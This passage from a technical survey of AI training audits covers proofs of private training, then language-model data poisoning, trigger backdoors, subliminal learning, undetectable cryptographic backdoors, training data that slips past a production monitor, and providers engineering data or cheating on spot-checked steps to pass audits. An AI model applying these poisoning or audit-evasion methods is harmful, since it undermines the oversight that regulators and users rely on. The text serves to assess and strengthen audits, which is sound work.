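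The certificate covers only the data that the provider committed to. If the provider had mixed information from one patient's record into many others before committing to the data, limiting the influence of each record would no longer protect that patient. Luck and colleagues list Confidential-DPproof among the certificates that engineered training data can defeat.

Newer systems extend the proofs to neural networks or make them faster. *VeriDP* (Abdolmaleki, Asadi and colleagues, 2026) proves each training step separately and merges the proofs into a single proof of about 4 kilobytes, which takes under 5 milliseconds to check. For ResNet18, an image classifier with 11 million parameters, proving 20 batches took 86 minutes on one processor core. At that rate, about 8.4 seconds per image, one pass through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would take nearly five days. VeriDP also derives the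 noise from the provider's own commitment instead of using the auditor's random number. This is convenient but looks weaker, because a provider could prepare many commitments in private and use the one whose noise it liked best.

Bell and colleagues avoid checking every training step for convex problems, where the error has a single valley and a gradient near zero means the model is close to the bottom. The provider can find that point by any method, then prove that the gradient there is small and that it added the right noise. For logistic regression on a dataset the size of MNIST, which has 60,000 images of handwritten digits, verification took three hours on a laptop, compared with about 100 hours for the earlier approach. The method doesn't apply to neural networks because their error doesn't have a single valley.

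Ge and colleagues, whose system dates from September 2026, use an enclave instead of a proof. It is for data centres whose AI chips are too old to have a protected mode. The ordinary chip does the heavy computation, and an enclave on the main processor supervises it:

1. The chip computes the average of the shrunken gradients and sends it to the enclave, which fixes it for that step.
2. The enclave decides at random whether to check the step, with a 10% chance in the main tests. If it does, it computes the gradients again itself.
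3. The enclave adds the noise and updates its own copy of the model.
4. Only then does it tell the chip which noise it used, so that the chip can make the same update.

The enclave has to accept small rounding differences, but it keeps a running total of those it finds and stops the run if the total gets too large.

For small language models in the GPT-2 and RoBERTa families, training took 4.4% to 14.9% longer than ordinary DP training. Ge and colleagues estimate that training entirely inside the enclave would have taken eight to nine times as long.

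If the enclave checks 10% of steps, it has a 99.5% chance of catching a provider that cheats on 50 steps, but only a 10% chance of catching one that cheats on a single step. Ge and colleagues accept this limitation because cheating on so few steps gained little. At an epsilon of 2, 50 false steps improved results by less than one percentage point on five of the six tasks and by 2.3 points on the sixth, and membership tests found no measurable extra leakage.

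These experiments assume that the provider cheats to get a more accurate model. A provider that wanted to memorise one person's record could do far more damage. If *M* of *T* steps are false and the dataset has *N* records, Ge and colleagues show that in the worst case the true epsilon exceeds the claimed one by a factor of about

```
square root of (1 + (M / T) × (4N² - 1))
```

They say this factor reaches the hundreds in practice, but it is much larger under their own CIFAR-10 settings. With 50,000 records and 50 false steps out of 5,000, it is about 10,000, which would turn a certified epsilon of 2 into 20,000. The enclave also ran on an AMD SEV-SNP machine, the type from which the TEE.fail researchers extracted secret keys, so the certificate is only as reliable as the physical security of the building that houses the machine.

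## Poisoned or engineered data that a correct audit still passes

A provider can commit to its data and prove that it trained on nothing else, but the model may still have a hidden flaw because the data were bad from the start. An outsider may poison an honest provider's data without the provider noticing, or a dishonest provider may prepare its own data so that the model passes the audit and behaves differently afterwards. An honest provider will willingly read its data and run extra tests to find the problem, but a dishonest one can change every record, and the auditor can't inspect the records.

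### A few hundred documents can be enough

Poisoning often aims to create a backdoor. The model behaves normally unless the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase, so ordinary tests can easily miss the backdoor.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents matters far more than their share of the training data. Earlier studies of pretraining assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share, such as 0.1%. That made large models look fairly safe, because 0.1% of a huge corpus is more text than most attackers could plant.

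They trained language models from scratch at four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training data. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the usual amount of clean text. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, producing 72 models.

The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Larger models learn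 more from each example, which may be why their extra clean text did not protect them.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that made it comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

An audit that certifies a percentage can pass training data that contains enough poisoned documents for this attack. If a provider proves that at most 0.01% of the tokens in the largest model's training data are bad, the data could still contain about 15,000 poisoned documents of average length, 62 times as many as the attack needed. Random sampling and differential privacy also offer little protection against an attack that needs so few documents.

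An outsider could probably plant that much text. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, or about 0.27% of Dolma, an open training corpus. That is about 1,700 times the share that sufficed for the largest model.

The figure of 250 documents may not hold for other behaviours or larger models, though. Behaviours more complex than writing gibberish may need more documents, and the largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models have. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive the later training that turns a model into a safe assistant. In a separate experiment, they found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched a model's language from English to German.

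### Records that look harmless

A provider who can read its data should find gibberish easily, because any language model would assign it a very low probability. Other harmful data looks normal to a reader.

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment as follows:

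1. They told a "teacher" model that it loved cats, then had it continue lists of random numbers.
2. They deleted every answer that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. They fine-tuned a "student" model on the remaining lists.
4. They asked the student about its favourite animal, and it named cats more often than before.

A predicate that looks for dangerous or biased wording couldn't flag these lists, because they contain no words. To recognise the risk, an auditor would have to know which model wrote the numbers and how it had been behaving. The European Union's disclosure form asks which models produced a provider's synthetic data, but an auditor can't tell from a model's name what instructions it was following when it produced the data.

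The effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on LoRA fine-tuning. It was strongest when the added matrices were of medium size and disappeared when all the weights were trained. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. One Qwen model that had learned from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, 19.9% with a different prompt and 12.9% with none. Cloud and colleagues had found the effect most reliably in OpenAI's models, but Nief and colleagues could not check whether the same explanation holds there because OpenAI does not disclose its fine-tuning method.

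*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that the teacher and student also have to start from the same weights. These conditions make subliminal learning an unlikely danger in ordinary web text and a more plausible one when a company fine-tunes a model on text written by another copy of it. A deliberate attack may be less limited. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of research papers, reports a form of subliminal poisoning that transfers between different base models and survives "oracle" filters, which usually means filters that use information a real defender would lack.

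Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production and still make a small research model misaligned. Clarke and colleagues found that poisoned data that has little effect on its own can create a backdoor once a developer adds clean data, so an audit that checks each dataset separately may miss the danger.

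### Backdoors that no test can find

Some backdoors are provably undetectable. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers an attacker who trains a model for someone else, such as a classifier that a bank will use to approve or refuse loans. The attacker keeps a secret key that shows how to change the classifier's decision on any application by altering the application slightly. "Undetectable" means that no efficient algorithm without the key can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one.

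They proved two main results, for testers with different powers:

| What the tester can see | Models covered | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model's answers | Any classifier | Nobody can forge a secure digital signature |
| The weights and the training data | Two simple kinds of model that use random features | Certain problems about lattices, or about finding a pattern hidden in random data, are hard |

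In the first result, the tester can't find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. The backdoor can also survive further training.

The second result matters more for data audits. The attacker uses the agreed data and training algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm uses. A proof about the dataset's contents would therefore be true, and so would a proof of training that accepted whatever random numbers the attacker supplied.

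Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three ways to close this gap. The checker can supply the random numbers, the trainer can prove that it drew them fairly, or several servers can generate them jointly, which works if at least one server is honest. Confidential-DPproof already combines random numbers from the trainer and the checker. The basic proposal by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leaves the gap open because it does not prove that the starting weights are random.

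The second result covers only random Fourier features, a method from 2007, and networks with a single hidden layer, so it is not a proof about today's language models. Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept. Other researchers have since written cryptographic backdoors directly into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind chatbots. A sound proof of training that covered every step from a fair random start should expose that method, because the declared training would not produce those weights.

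### Can poisoning hide a backdoor as well?

Outsiders who poison a corpus do not control the random numbers or the weights. Kaneko argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) that they therefore cannot achieve the same kind of secrecy as a cryptographic backdoor.

A backdoor's trigger can be treated as a rule that sorts inputs into those that set off the backdoor and those that do not. The attacker knows the rule, but the model has to learn it from labelled examples in the poisoned data. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same training and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the defender cannot find it, but the attack also fails because the model cannot learn it either.

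Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. With an easy secret rule about lists of numbers and 10,000 trigger examples, the poisoned models followed the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models recovered it with 85% to 93%. With a rule of the kind used in cryptography, both sides stayed at about 50%, which is no better than guessing. The poisoned models had partly memorised their training examples but could not apply the rule to new ones. The results for three published attacks were similar:

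| What the trigger consists of | Accuracy of the poisoned model | Accuracy of the defender |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| A writing style | 79% | 80% |
| A statistical pattern in the choice of words | 90% | 88% |

These figures come close to measuring how well a defender can do with the data in hand, but they assume the defender already has thousands of examples and knows which of them contain the trigger. In practice, finding those examples is the hard part, and Kaneko distinguishes recovering a rule from noticing that a backdoor exists.

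In one experiment, the defender had to find its own examples by running an existing search tool on the poisoned model. The trigger was a set of phrases that all had to appear together. The defender recovered the rule when the set had up to eight phrases, though it usually needed more examples than before. With ten phrases, most attempts did not recover the rule within the 10,000-example limit. Even in this experiment, the defender knew in advance what the backdoor made the model say.

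The theorem also applies only when the poison's labels are its sole source of information about the rule. It excludes inputs that the attacker has optimised against a secret key. Souly and colleagues cite an indirect poisoning method that teaches a model a response that never appears in its training data, and they warn that providers can't rely on data filtering alone to rule out backdoors.

### What an honest provider can do

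**Tracing records to their source** helps most when the source is small and careful. A hospital can sign each record it supplies, and a provider can prove that it trained only on signed records. The signature shows who supplied a record but not whether the record is harmless. If an attacker edits a Wikipedia article before a crawler collects it, the provider can still correctly prove that the poisoned text came from Wikipedia.

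A log of the training data is still useful after someone discovers an attack. Once investigators identify the poisoned documents, they could search logs like Liu and Sharma's for exact copies and find out which models trained on them.

**Searching for known patterns** works for triggers that researchers have already seen. If the trigger is a single rare phrase, a provider can delete every document containing it or block the phrase when users type it. Kaneko explains that this fails for richer triggers because an attacker whose trigger is a writing style can produce a new example for every one the defender blocks. A zero-knowledge proof that a corpus contains no known pattern has the same weakness.

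**Testing the finished model** does not require finding the poison. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that a person working with an automated auditing agent had identified all three models trained for overt sabotage and flagged neither of two harmless ones. This is encouraging, but the sample is very small. A method that missed 60% of such models would still catch all three about once in 16 attempts. *AI Safety at the Frontier* adds that the audit needed people to read transcripts by hand, and that automated agents alone missed subtle sabotage. A backdoor would probably be harder to find than overt sabotage, because the tester has to come across the trigger first.

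These checks make an attack harder, but none of them can certify that a corpus is free of poisoned data. An honest provider has good reason to use them all.

### When the provider prepares the data

A dishonest provider can prepare its training data specifically to pass an audit. Luck and colleagues examined nine published schemes for certifying that a hidden model is accurate, fair or differentially private, eight of which rely on cryptographic evidence. Three schemes were vulnerable to this attack, and three more would be vulnerable if the auditor used a public test set, which their designers mention as an option. The other three withstood the attack.

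In experiments by Luck and colleagues, a model could pass an audit with over 99% accuracy and then score under 30% on fresh samples from the same source. They also tested fairness by measuring the gap between men and women in how often the model gave one particular prediction. The gap was close to zero on the audit data and close to its maximum on new data. A proof of training would not have exposed the provider, because it had trained the model on the data it committed to and had not broken any cryptography.

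These experiments mainly used decision trees trained on six standard datasets, with audit sets of 500 or 1,000 records. Luck and colleagues report preliminary results for neural networks but did not test large language models. In some tests, the provider needed only a small fraction of the audit set in advance.

The cause is a gap between the statement that the provider proves and the one that the auditor cares about:

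```
proved:    the model passes on this particular test set
wanted:    the model would probably pass on a fresh test set from the same source
```

A zero-knowledge proof establishes only the exact statement it covers, and that statement is about a fixed set of records. If an insurance company knows which 1,000 claims the auditor will use, it can handle those correctly, unjustly refuse most others, and still give a valid proof that it handled the 1,000 correctly.

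Comparing the training data with the audit data does not solve this. Luck and colleagues tried Welch's *t*-test, which compares averages, and Levene's test, which compares how widely values are spread. The engineered data regularly passed both. Luck and colleagues also proved that a provider can always prepare data that pass Welch's test, because two datasets can match on such summaries and still produce very different models. This weakens proposals to prove in zero knowledge that hidden data pass statistical tests, at least as a defence against a provider who controls every record.

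### A definition that covers new cases

Luck and colleagues propose a stricter definition of a secure audit. It keeps the usual requirements of completeness, binding commitments and zero knowledge, and adds that a model which behaves badly on the whole distribution of cases should almost always fail the audit, however the provider produced it.

The definition has to allow a small margin, because the auditor tests only a sample. For accuracy, let *t* be the highest acceptable error rate, *d* the margin and *n* the number of test cases:

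```
the audit passes the model if its error on the sample is at most t + d
a model with a true error of at most t almost always passes
a model with a true error above t + 2d almost always fails
chance of a wrong verdict in either case ≤ 2 × exp(-2 × n × d²)
```

Suppose the auditor accepts an error rate of 5% and sets the margin at two percentage points. With 10,000 test cases, the chance of a wrong verdict is at most 0.07%. A model that passes therefore almost certainly has a true error rate of at most 9%. Halving the margin to one point takes 40,000 cases.

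The protocol that achieves this has three steps:

1. The provider commits to its model.
2. The auditor draws test cases at random and sends them to the provider.
3. The provider proves in zero knowledge that the committed model meets the threshold on those cases.

This order, which zkLLMPoT also uses, makes the test cases independent of the model and its training data, so the provider cannot prepare for the test. Luck and colleagues prove that the protocol meets their definition with any secure commitment and proof system. They say three of the vulnerable accuracy schemes would need little change beyond adopting this order.

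This method constantly requires new data, because test cases the provider has already seen are no use for auditing its next model. The auditor can collect more cases, hide them with multi-party computation, or keep checking the model on customers' own queries. Two of the three schemes that held up use customers' queries. The auditor also has to keep the cases secret until the provider commits, and the cases have to resemble those customers will bring.

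Differential privacy remains an open problem, since no set of test cases can show that training was private. Luck and colleagues suggest having each person sign their own record to stop a provider from spreading one person's data over many records. They leave designing such a system to future work.

Fresh test cases rarely expose backdoors. If a trigger appears in one input in a million, a random sample of 10,000 has only a 1% chance of including it, and one wrong answer would not change the audit's result anyway. The undetectable backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues likewise affect only inputs that almost never occur naturally.

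The certificate also covers the model's behaviour, not the contents of its dataset, so a developer that had trained on stolen medical records could still pass, as with zkLLMPoT. To find out whether its 500 benchmark questions were in the corpus, the regulator still needs a predicate that runs over the committed data.
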